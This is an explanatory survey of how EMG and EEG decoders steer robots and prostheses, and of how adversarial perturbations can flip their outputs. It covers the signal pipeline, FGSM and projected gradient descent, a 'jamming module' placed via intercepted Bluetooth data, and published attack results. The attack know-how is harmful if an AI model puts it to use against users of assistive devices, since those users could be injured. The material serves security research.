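# Adversarial attacks on EMG and EEG decoders that control robots

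## How does a robot take commands from muscle and brain signals?

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, in the systems discussed here through electrodes on the skin. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the electrical activity of the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors have long used both for diagnosis, and engineers also use them to control machines such as prosthetic hands, exoskeletons, wheelchairs and robot arms. A program called a decoder turns a stretch of signal into a label such as "close hand" or "turn left", and the robot carries out the command assigned to that label. The decoder is usually a classifier trained on examples. Early EEG interfaces mostly moved a cursor on a screen. Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* that controlling robots for everyday tasks has become increasingly common.

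An adversarial attack on such a system is a small, deliberate disturbance of the signal that makes the decoder output a command the user did not intend. Judging its effect on a robot requires knowing what happens to the signal on its way to the motors and how often the decoder is wrong without an attack.

### From the skin to the motors

The command for a voluntary movement reaches the muscle through motor neurons. Each neuron sets off between 100 and 1,000 muscle fibres, so the muscle acts as an amplifier, as Yang, Soh and colleagues explain in *EMGBench* (2024). An electrode on the forearm picks up the sum of the nearby discharges. This signal, called surface EMG, ranges from about 0.1 microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt) to 5 millivolts (mV, thousandths of a volt), at frequencies of 10 to 500 Hz, according to the review *Vertically Aligned Nanopillar Electrodes*. It appears slightly before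 the limb moves. Muscles in the remaining part of an amputated forearm still produce it, so it can control a prosthetic hand.

Scalp EEG is far weaker than EMG. Its amplitude is roughly 1 to 100 µV, mostly between 1 and 30 Hz, according to the medical review *Unveiling the Multifaceted Problems Associated with Dysrhythmia*. Tissue and bone weaken the signal on its way to the scalp and blur together the contributions of neighbouring patches of cortex. One microvolt of stray voltage is a thousandth of a 1 mV muscle burst but a tenth of a 10 µV brain rhythm. Mains wiring, eye blinks and a clenched jaw can each add more than that at the scalp, so an EEG decoder has to find its pattern in a recording where much of the voltage is unrelated to the command. A disturbance large enough to affect the decoder can also go unnoticed among the expected noise.

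An amplifier measures the difference between two electrodes, which cancels interference that reaches both equally. A converter then samples that difference hundreds or thousands of times a second and stores each value as a number. Software filters remove slow drift, mains hum and anything else outside the useful band. The decoder needs a finite piece of this continuous stream, so the software cuts out a window (in EEG experiments, often a trial). A longer window gives the decoder more information but makes the robot slower to respond.

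Written out, one window is a table *x* with a row for each channel and a column for each moment. The decoder computes a score *f*ₖ(*x*) for every possible command *k* and outputs the one with the highest score:

ŷ = argmaxₖ *f*ₖ(*x*)

Only the ranking counts. If two commands score almost equally, a slight change in *x* can be enough to swap them.

The robot's control system then has to turn the label into a movement. *High-density Electromyography for Effective Gesture-based Control of Physically Assistive Mobile Manipulators* (2023) describes a system whose decoder distinguishes ten hand and wrist gestures. The robot's gripper opens and closes when the user's fingers do. A conventional feedback controller keeps the motors at the commanded position and speed. Movements start slowly and speed up while the user holds the gesture, so a single wrong label moves this robot less than a wrong label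 that persists.

Finally, the user sees what the robot did and reacts. If a gesture failed, the user will repeat it or make it slightly differently. Recorded data cannot capture this reaction, which is one reason to distinguish tests on recordings from tests with a live user.

### Four brain responses that can carry a command

EEG interfaces use either rhythms that the brain produces by itself or its responses to outside stimuli, a division that *P300 ERP System Utilizing Wireless Visual Stimulus Presentation Devices* also uses. Motor imagery interfaces use the brain's own rhythms. When a person imagines moving the right hand, the 8 to 13 Hz rhythm over the left motor area weakens, much as it does in a real movement. Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues (2025), in *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control*, measured this drop in 21 people who imagined moving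 single fingers. Fingers on the same hand are hard to tell apart because they activate small, heavily overlapping regions of the cortex.

The P300 is a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a rare event that the person is waiting for. A screen flashes options in random order, such as the rooms a wheelchair could drive to. The user attends to one option, and mainly the flashes of that option produce a P300. The response is small compared with the ongoing EEG, so systems commonly combine several rounds of flashes before choosing one.

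With steady-state visually evoked potentials (SSVEP), each option flickers at its own rate. Looking at a target that flickers at 12 Hz produces an EEG rhythm at 12 Hz and its multiples at the back of the head. The decoder only has to find which of the known frequencies is strongest. Users need little training, but staring at flickering lights is tiring.

An error-related potential is a brain signal that occurs when a person notices a mistake, either their own or a machine's. The person produces it without training or deliberate effort, so a robot can use it as a kind of veto.

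### The standard decoders

An older and still common recipe for motor imagery combines spatial filters with a linear classifier. A spatial filter *w* gives each electrode a weight and adds the weighted voltages into one signal. The method of common spatial patterns picks the weights that maximise

(*w*ᵀΣ₁*w*) / (*w*ᵀΣ₂*w*)

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the average covariance matrices of the EEG for two imagined movements. The combined signal then varies strongly during one movement and weakly during the other. A linear classifier takes the logarithm of that variance for a few such filters, adds the values up with fixed weights and compares the total with a threshold. The filter-bank version repeats the procedure in several frequency bands. For the P300 and other evoked responses, a related method called xDAWN looks for weights that lift the response out of the background.

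Neural networks learn the filters and the classifier together. The most common type is the convolutional network, which slides small filters along the input to detect a pattern anywhere in the window. EEGNet is a compact convolutional network for EEG. Its first layer filters each channel in time, its second combines the electrodes with spatial filters, and later layers summarise the result and score the commands. Ding and colleagues used EEGNet-8,2, named for its eight temporal filters and the two spatial filters for each.

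Two other convolutional networks, ShallowConvNet and DeepConvNet, appear often in research on attacks. ShallowConvNet filters the signal in time and then across electrodes, squares the result, averages it and takes the logarithm. This is close to the older method's band-power calculation, except that training sets all the weights together. DeepConvNet starts with the same two filters and adds more convolutional layers, so it can learn more complicated patterns but needs more training data.

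Traditional EMG decoders calculate a few quantities per channel, such as the mean absolute voltage or the number of times the signal crosses zero, and feed them to a linear classifier. These simple decoders perform rather well over time. *Literature survey on machine learning techniques for enhancing accuracy* (Le, in Het Panhuis and Alici, 2025) describes an experiment with seven gestures over several days. The linear classifier kept an accuracy of 97.75% without retraining, while a classifier with curved decision boundaries fell to 78% on the same features.

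Some convolutional networks for EMG treat the voltages from a dense grid of electrodes as pixels in an image. In one test that Le and colleagues cite, such a network recognised eight gestures from a single instant with 89.3% accuracy, and a majority vote over 149 instants raised this to 99.0%. Other networks slide their filters along time only. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) presents a wristband whose decoder combines a convolutional layer with three recurrent layers, which carry information forward from one moment to the next. The wristband records 16 channels, each sampled 2,000 times a second.

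### A robot that listens to both signals

*Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018) describes a Baxter robot at MIT that combines an EEG decoder with an EMG decoder. The robot moved a power drill to one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. A light showed the human supervisor which target was correct. The robot then picked a target at random, with a 70% chance of choosing the correct one, and began to reach for it.

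Seven untrained people supervised the robot, each wearing an EEG cap and two pairs of EMG electrodes on the right forearm. If the EEG decoder detected an error-related potential, the robot stopped. The user then flexed or extended the right hand to scroll left or right through the targets, and 3.5 seconds without another gesture confirmed the choice. A gesture could also interrupt the robot at any time, in case the EEG decoder missed a mistake.

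The EEG decoder worked once per trial. A switch under the robot's arm marked the moment when the arm lifted off the table. Amplifiers sampled 48 electrodes 256 times a second, and the software kept the stretch from 200 to 800 milliseconds after lift-off, filtered it to 1–10 Hz and discarded all but nine electrodes near the midline of the head. This left 1,386 numbers. Two neural networks each turned them into a score, and the system compared the average score with a threshold. For each network the team had picked the threshold that minimised

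√((1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)²)

where sensitivity is the share of real errors that the decoder catches and specificity the share of correct moves that it lets pass. The formula gives both kinds of failure equal weight. The system used the average of the two thresholds. The supervisors had instructions not to gesture during this period, so that activity related to the gesture would not contaminate the EEG.

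The EMG decoder ran continuously. Its 16-bit converter covered a range of 0.4 volts in steps of about 6 µV. This was fine enough for muscle signals but too coarse for much of the EEG, which went through separate amplifiers. The software kept frequencies from 5 to 400 Hz, flipped negative voltages to positive and smoothed the result into an envelope that rises as the muscle tenses. Eighty times a second, it took the last 1.2 seconds of both envelopes, shifted each down to zero and scaled them together so that the highest peak became 1. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units received these 192 numbers and classified them as left, right or rest.

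Because of the scaling, the system does not need to know how strong a user's signals are. The scaling also removes the signal's absolute size, so faint activity in an otherwise quiet window reaches the network at full amplitude. As a last filter, the system declared a gesture only if it made up at least 60% of the latest twelve network outputs, which covered 150 milliseconds.

Both decoders had been trained only on other people's recordings. The robot's first choice was correct in 69.5% of trials, and its final choice, after human intervention, was correct in 97.3%. Neither decoder was nearly that accurate in live use. The EMG decoder recognised 65.8% of left gestures and 85.2% of right ones. It missed nearly all the others entirely, but mistook six left gestures for right ones and never the reverse. Earlier in the session, when users gestured on cue, it had produced exactly one correct detection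 in 92.8% of trials. The team later put the EEG decoder's live accuracy at 54%, which is barely better than chance because the decoder did about equally well on mistaken and correct moves.

The task still succeeded because the supervisor could see the robot and had time to gesture again. Recognising a gesture took about 1.1 seconds from the start of the motion. Trials in which the EEG decoder signalled an error and the user chose a new target lasted on average 8.2 seconds longer than those without intervention. This delay is acceptable for a drilling robot that can wait, but it may not be for an exoskeleton in mid-step.

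### How often decoders fail with no attacker present

An attacker's successes have to be measured against the errors the decoder makes when it is not under attack. The rate of these errors varies greatly with the signal, the number of commands and, most of all, the test conditions.

| Work | Task | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | EEG, two imagined finger movements | Live, robotic hand, 21 experienced users | 80.56% (guessing: 50%) |
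| Ding and colleagues | EEG, three imagined finger movements | Same users | 60.61% (guessing: 33%) |
| Kaifosh and Reardon | EMG, seven thumb and finger actions | Live, computer task, 24 new users | 89–95%, depending on the action |
| Yang and colleagues | EMG, nine datasets with differing gestures | Recorded, person absent from the training data | About 12–84%, best result per dataset |
| Yang and colleagues | The same datasets | Recorded, after tuning on 20% of the person's data | About 45–97%, best result per dataset |

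The EEG figures come from favourable conditions. All 21 participants were able-bodied and had used such interfaces before, and the decoder was trained further on data from the first half of the same session. A trial also counted as correct if most of its segments were correct, but the robotic finger moved with the running output, so a correct trial could still include some wrong movements. Even so, the three-finger decoder chose the wrong finger in about two trials out of five. Work with the intended users has begun. *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control in BCI-Naïve Stroke Survivors* reports on nine people who did the same finger tasks over eleven sessions each, four of which were for practice and for training the decoder.

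EMG is considerably more accurate. The wristband got about one action in fourteen wrong, averaged over the seven actions, when tested on people whose data was not used to train it. Some of those errors were the users' own, since people also made wrong moves when they did the task with a game controller. Kaifosh and Reardon, who work at Meta, reached this accuracy by training on recordings from thousands of participants. The wristband controls a computer, and using it to control a robot would add further errors.

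Without training data on that scale, a decoder can fail badly on a new user. The 12% in the table comes from people with forearm amputations, for whom such decoders matter most. A little data from the new user often helps a great deal. On one dataset with seven gestures, about eight seconds of recordings brought accuracy to 93%. But the gain may not last until the next day. On the CapgMyo dataset, Yang and colleagues obtained 89% when the tuning and test data came from the same day and 62% when they came from different days.

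In their survey, Le and colleagues describe the same gap for prosthetic hands. Many laboratory studies report accuracies above 90%, but accuracy can drop below 50% in real-world conditions, where electrodes shift, skin contact changes, the arm moves to another position, and the user tires or squeezes harder than during training. They link this unreliability to the high share of users who give up their EMG prostheses.

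Most of these percentages count only moments when the user meant to give a command. They leave out false activations, in which a decoder that runs all day mistakes ordinary movements for commands. The MIT system did this 17 times in about five hours, or roughly once every 18 minutes, with people who were mostly sitting behind a robot. Daily life involves far more muscle activity, so *On-Demand Myoelectric Control Using Wake Gestures to Eliminate False Activations* (2024) proposes that the user first make a special gesture to switch the control on, much as a spoken phrase activates a voice assistant.

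## How can a tiny change flip a decoder's answer, and does the stop-sign comparison hold?

Shifted electrodes, tired muscles and eye blinks can disturb a signal enough to make a decoder err. An attacker can cause errors deliberately with much smaller disturbances. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, were the first to study this weakness in EEG decoders.

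In the best-known example, a classifier read a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) cite this in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* as a precedent for attacks on biosignals. Whether it is a good precedent depends on why such small changes work and on what happened when researchers tried similar tricks on real cars.

### Defining the attack

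An adversarial perturbation *δ* is a table of numbers with the same shape as the signal window *x*. The attacker adds it to *x* so that the decoder outputs a wrong label, and keeps it small by a rule such as

|*δ*(*c*, *t*)| ≤ ε for every channel *c* and every moment *t*

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, means little without knowing how the signal was scaled. EEG software often rescales the voltages before decoding so that their standard deviation is about 1. If the standard deviation was originally 10 µV, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of up to half a microvolt at each point. The signal-to-perturbation ratio instead compares the overall power of the signal with that of the perturbation. In Zhang and Wu's tests on imagined movements, ε = 0.05 corresponded to a ratio of about 25.5 decibels, so the perturbation's amplitude was roughly a nineteenth of the signal's.

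*DeepFool* (2015), which presents an attack on image classifiers, instead defines the adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that flips the label. The size of that change shows how close a single trial is to an error, whereas a fixed budget shows how many trials an attacker can spoil with a given disturbance.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the decoder outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular label. Suppose a prosthetic hand has the commands "open", "close" and "rest", and its user is holding a cup. An untargeted attack might turn "close" into "rest", which may not change the grip. A targeted attack that produces "open" would make the hand drop the cup. With only two commands, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

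Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the decoder's architecture and all its parameters. This could be an insider, someone with a leaked copy, or the manufacturer testing the worst case. A gray-box attacker knows only the training data, perhaps because they come from a public dataset, and uses them to train a substitute decoder. A black-box attacker knows neither the model nor its training data, but can feed signals to the decoder, for instance after buying the same commercial headset, and train a substitute on its answers. Gray-box and black-box attackers compute perturbations that fool their substitute and rely on transferability, the tendency of such perturbations to fool other models for the same task.

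These categories no longer cover every case. Developers can now take a public EEG encoder, a network already trained on large collections of recordings, and adapt it to their own task. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) gave an attacker such an encoder and a small set of labelled trials from the same task. The attacker could not access the finished decoders or observe their answers, but the perturbations still fooled those decoders in tests on three EEG tasks. Keeping a decoder secret therefore protects it less if its main component is public.

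### Thousands of small pushes in one direction

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear decoder with two commands. It multiplies every number in the window by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A positive score means "right" and a negative score means "left". A perturbation changes the score by *w*₁*δ*₁ + *w*₂*δ*₂ + …, whatever the original signal was. To raise the score as much as the budget allows, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that every term increases the score. Reversing the sign of every change lowers the score by the same amount.

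A window with 22 channels and 256 samples per channel contains 5,632 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each number by ε = 0.05, each change shifts the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. When the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, these shifts add up to 5,632 × 0.0005 ≈ 2.8. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about √5,632 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.04, even though each number changes by the same amount as before.

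If the 5,632 inputs were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, the score would normally vary by about 0.75 from trial to trial. The matched perturbation would shift it by 2.8, almost four times that amount, and the random one would shift it by a twentieth of that amount. These proportions will differ in a real decoder because EEG signals are correlated across neighbouring samples and electrodes.

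Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that an attacker's effect on an image classifier's score grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each input stays the same size. They tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range between black and white raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

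Zhang and Wu compared random and deliberately shaped perturbations on 22-channel EEG recordings of four imagined movements. EEGNet, the compact network that Ding and colleagues used for their robotic hand, classified 67.1% of the unaltered trials correctly. Random perturbations of plus or minus 0.05 lowered its accuracy to 65.5%. White-box perturbations of the same size lowered it to 15.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the attack steers the decoder away from the label it would otherwise give. A user's experience with ordinary noise is therefore a poor guide to how the decoder will respond to a deliberate perturbation.

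### Where the linear picture stops

A deep network has no single list of weights. Close to a given input, however, its score changes almost in proportion to the change in the input, much as a short piece of a smooth curve looks straight:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + …

The number *g*₁ is the slope of the score with respect to the first input, *g*₂ is the slope with respect to the second, and so on. Together these slopes form the gradient, which takes the place of the weights. The attacker again gives the change in each input the same sign as its slope.

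Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a tiny change can flip a network's answer because engineers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. One common part is the rectified linear unit, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Geometrically, the window is a point in a 5,632-dimensional space, and a decision boundary separates the points labelled "left" from those labelled "right". Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a linear classifier withstands random perturbations about √*d* times as large as the smallest adversarial one, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For 5,632 dimensions the factor is about 75, the same ratio as in the example above. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary curves only gently, and the team's measurements on image networks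 agreed with it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) illustrates this with slices through a network's input space. In most random slices the boundary is far from the data point, but it is close in a few particular directions.

An attacker who disturbs electrodes from outside cannot choose every sample freely. Fawzi and colleagues studied a related case, in which the attacker can only combine a limited number of randomly chosen directions. If the number of directions is 1% of the number of input dimensions, the attacker needs about ten times the smallest amplitude that works with full control, which is still much less than random noise would need. Physical constraints are not random, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much they would raise the required amplitude.

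In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed a weakness in the linear explanation. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, but its slopes change at the borders between them. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed the straight line between the two and found that it crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction. The slopes along it differed from those at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines.

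The gradient at the starting point therefore helps an attacker choose a direction, but it doesn't reliably predict how far the score will move. The attacker can compensate by taking several small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

Some EEG decoders are nonlinear for another reason. ShallowConvNet squares the filtered signal to measure the strength of a brain rhythm. To make the rhythm look stronger, a perturbation has to raise the filtered signal when it is positive and lower it when it is negative, so the right direction depends on where the rhythm is in its cycle. Zhang and Wu's white-box attack still cut the network's accuracy from 75.2% to 17.1%, but it used the whole recorded trial, which a live attacker would not have.

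### What the stickers did

The perturbations described so far existed only as numbers in a computer. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) wanted one that would keep working on a real object as a camera approached it from changing distances and angles. They chose road signs partly because an attacker can reach a sign without access to a car's software.

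The attack confined all changes to patches on the sign's surface, so that the result would resemble graffiti. It then searched for a pattern *δ* that made the following sum as small as possible:

λ‖*Mδ*‖ + *P*(*δ*) + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*Mδ*)), "Speed Limit 45")

The mask *M* keeps the pattern within the patches, and the first term limits its size. *P* is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Each *x*ᵢ is a view of the sign under different conditions, and *T*ᵢ fits the pattern to that view. *J* measures how far the classifier *f* is from outputting "Speed Limit 45". The search averages over many views, so it favours a pattern that works from most positions over one that works perfectly from only one.

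The team printed the pattern as black and white stickers, put them on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier, trained on 17 kinds of American road signs, labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, with a confidence between 37% and 79%. They also filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted in a car as they drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled, but recognised an unaltered stop sign in every frame. A version with the words "LOVE" and "HATE" on the sign worked in only two thirds of the photographs.

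No car acted on any of these labels. The team had built the classifier, knew all its parameters, and cropped every image by hand so the sign filled the frame. With less careful cropping, the share of images labelled "Speed Limit 45" fell to about 70%. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, reported the team's caution that the attack would most likely not work unchanged on existing self-driving cars.

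### From a cropped photograph to a car on sale

A car's camera sees a whole street, so its software needs a detector to find the sign and then label it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the Eykholt team's own pictures and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that the close cropping had removed much of the variation in size and angle that a pattern must survive on the road. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reached a similar conclusion with other attack methods. Most of its printed signs lost their effect when the camera moved, especially at greater distances.

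The sticker team then designed new patterns for detectors. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) reported that YOLO missed the stop sign in almost all video frames and recognised it only from about 3 to 4 feet away. The same stickers worked on Faster R-CNN, though less reliably. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) added an attack in which inconspicuous stickers made a detector report a stop sign that did not exist.

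*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently misled the sign recognition of one production car on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025) tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a commercial system, but they did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

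Many of the attacks likely failed because commercial systems often keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, a design that the paper calls spatial memorization. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to prevent detection during the whole approach, while a brief false detection may be enough to fake one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, faked signs with generated patterns that look like logos or street art but that the software detects as traffic signs. These succeeded in 97% of tests on the commercial systems of two leading car brands. The low success rate in the NDSS study therefore does not mean that commercial cars are safe from such attacks in general.

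### Does the comparison carry over to muscle and brain signals?

The road-sign experiments show that someone can mislead a commercial machine by changing what its sensors pick up, without touching its software. A robot that takes commands from electrodes also relies on sensors, so the same kind of attack is possible in principle. The experiments also show that an isolated classifier is much easier to fool than a complete product that uses one.

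On that scale, Zhang and Wu's EEG experiment comes before the stop-sign stickers. They inserted the perturbation digitally, between the signal-cleaning software and the decoder, so it did not have to pass through skin, electrodes, an amplifier or a filter. The equivalent in the road-sign research is a photograph altered on a computer.

The effect of a false output also depends on how the robot stores or combines decisions, as it does in cars. The MIT drilling robot accepted a muscle gesture only if at least eight of twelve consecutive outputs agreed, so a single false output would not have moved it. A wheelchair that drives itself to a selected room is more like a car that remembers a sign, because one false selection may start the whole trip.

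A stop sign stays in place, so an attacker can photograph it, spend days on the computation and return with stickers. An EEG trial lasts about a second, and the next one will be different. An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each trial needs the complete trial before starting. *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) points out this limitation in Zhang and Wu's method. A perturbation prepared in advance can avoid this problem if it works on most trials.

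People can also check a stop sign by eye. The stickers had to pass as graffiti, and a driver could still read the word "STOP" and brake. Hardly anyone looks at raw EEG while using a wheelchair, and someone who did could not easily read the intended command from it. Wu and colleagues note that labelling physiological recordings by hand is laborious, and impossible for wearable devices with huge numbers of users. A biosignal attacker therefore has less need to hide the perturbation from people, and is more likely to be limited by the equipment and by any software that checks the signal for anomalies. Only the user knows which command was intended, so other people have no object like the sign to check the decoder's answer against.

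Biosignals are also noisy and personal, whereas American stop signs look much alike, so an attacker can buy one and practise on it at home. EEG varies between people, and even between sessions with the same person, so a perturbation that works on one user may fail on the next. This variation also makes decoding harder. When Zhang and Wu tested EEGNet on people absent from its training data, its accuracy in classifying four imagined movements was only 45.0% before any attack, and 23.7% under a white-box attack.

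Differences between people did not reliably protect the decoders from a black-box attacker either. In another test, the decoders were trained on recordings from seven people, and the attacker trained a substitute on recordings from two others. When the substitute and the target both used EEGNet, accuracy on the seven people's remaining trials fell from 56.0% to 23.5%. When the substitute used EEGNet but the target used ShallowConvNet, accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 53.9%. In this comparison, the choice of network affected the attacker's success far more than the use of different people's recordings.

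## How are perturbations computed for a single EEG trial?

Most attacks on EEG decoders use backpropagation, an algorithm that engineers also use to train the decoders. During training, a loss function *J*(*x*, *y*) measures how badly the decoder does on a window *x* with the correct label *y*. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to *y*, which is close to zero when the decoder is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the loss, and the training software adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each recorded voltage would affect the loss, and changes the voltages to raise it.

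### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here ∇ₓ*J* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the window. As with the linear decoder, every voltage changes by the full ε in whichever direction helps the attacker. The size of the gradient at each voltage doesn't matter, because the budget limits each value separately and an attacker gains nothing by leaving part of it unused. For a deep network, this method only approximates the best perturbation, but it takes little computation because it needs the gradient only once.

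To force a particular command, the attacker replaces *y* with that command's label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

The original recipe requires the true label. A researcher can look it up in the dataset, but an attacker does not know which movement a user is imagining. Zhang and Wu therefore replaced *y* with the decoder's own prediction *f*(*x*), and called this the unsupervised fast gradient sign method. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already recommended the same replacement in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, for a different reason. After training on perturbed pictures, their image classifiers sometimes classified perturbed pictures more accurately than clean ones, because the true label had shaped the perturbation in a predictable way that the classifiers had learned to recognise.

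An attack that uses the predicted label pushes the decoder away from its current answer, right or wrong. If there are only two labels, flipping a wrong answer corrects it, so an attack that flips every answer reduces an accuracy of 80% to 20%, not zero. This makes weak decoders look more resistant than they are, because they start with more errors for the attack to correct.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

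Projected gradient descent repeats the sign step with a smaller size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

The projection Π keeps the change to each value within the budget ε. If ε is 0.05 and α is 0.01, seven steps in the same direction would move a value by 0.07, but the projection limits the change to 0.05. Later steps can still reverse the change if the slope changes sign.

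In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how reliable this search is by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at very different perturbations, but their losses were similar, and none was far higher than the rest. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much more damaging perturbation. The evidence comes from image networks and isn't a proof, but it made the method a common test of defences, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

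A one-step attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Kurakin and colleagues trained an image classifier on one-step perturbations, and it classified 73.9% of images correctly under a one-step attack with their largest budget. When they repeated the step with the same budget, accuracy fell to 1.5%.

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) uses both methods as its two white-box tests on EEG. It also describes a variant by Feng and colleagues that combines projected gradient descent with a mask, which restricts the changes to a few channels and moments in the trial. Changing 5% of the data lowered accuracy by 77% on average.

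Gradient attacks can also fail on decoders that are vulnerable. Developers often reduce a decoder's numerical precision so that it runs on low-power hardware. Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so a simple gradient calculation may not find a damaging perturbation even where one exists. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of compressed motor-imagery decoders, warns that such models can look robust under weak gradient tests.

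### Zhang and Wu's experiment

Zhang and Wu attacked decoders for three tasks with public recordings:

- **P300.** Eight people, four of them disabled, watched six images flash on a laptop. The decoder had to tell from one second of 32-channel EEG whether the latest image was the one the person was waiting for. Each person contributed about 3,300 trials.
- **Error-related responses.** Sixteen people used a P300 speller, which selects letters by their brain responses, and then saw whether it had chosen correctly. The decoder had to distinguish good from bad feedback in 1.3 seconds of 56-channel EEG, with 340 trials per person.
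- **Motor imagery.** Nine people imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue while 22 electrodes recorded them. Each person contributed 576 trials.

Three networks were trained for each task: EEGNet (only about 1,000 parameters), DeepConvNet and ShallowConvNet. The perturbation budget was 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.05 for motor imagery. In the P300 task, the software subtracted the mean and divided the signal by ten, so a budget of 0.1 allowed a change of up to 1 µV if the recordings were in microvolts. The signal-to-perturbation ratio was about 20 decibels in the first two tasks.

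Zhang and Wu inserted the perturbation just before the decoder, using a program they called a "jamming module". They argued that an attacker could install one because many systems send cleaned EEG to a computer, a phone or the cloud for decoding. Wu and colleagues pointed to an existing tool, BtleJuice, that can intercept and modify the Bluetooth data of a consumer EEG device.

The following table gives the percentage of trials that each decoder classified correctly when its training and test data came from the same person. In the gray-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute decoder on the same data as the target, using either the target's type of network or one of the other two.

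| Task | Decoder | No attack | Random noise | White-box | Gray-box, same type | Gray-box, other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 81.7 | 81.6 | 19.5 | 23.4 | 28.3–67.5 |
| P300 | DeepConvNet | 83.7 | 83.5 | 20.5 | 30.7 | 38.7–71.1 |
| P300 | ShallowConvNet | 82.4 | 82.6 | 18.7 | 32.4 | 63.9–67.6 |
| Error response | EEGNet | 77.0 | 76.9 | 23.5 | 42.8 | 53.8–69.9 |
| Error response | DeepConvNet | 72.2 | 72.3 | 35.4 | 52.9 | 58.6–67.2 |
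| Error response | ShallowConvNet | 70.8 | 70.7 | 31.6 | 47.7 | 65.4–68.1 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 67.1 | 65.5 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 35.5–46.8 |
| Motor imagery | DeepConvNet | 53.2 | 52.5 | 25.9 | 37.4 | 35.5–50.7 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowConvNet | 75.2 | 72.1 | 17.1 | 22.9 | 55.8–61.3 |

Random noise of the same size changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in the two-label tasks and by up to 3.1 points in motor imagery.

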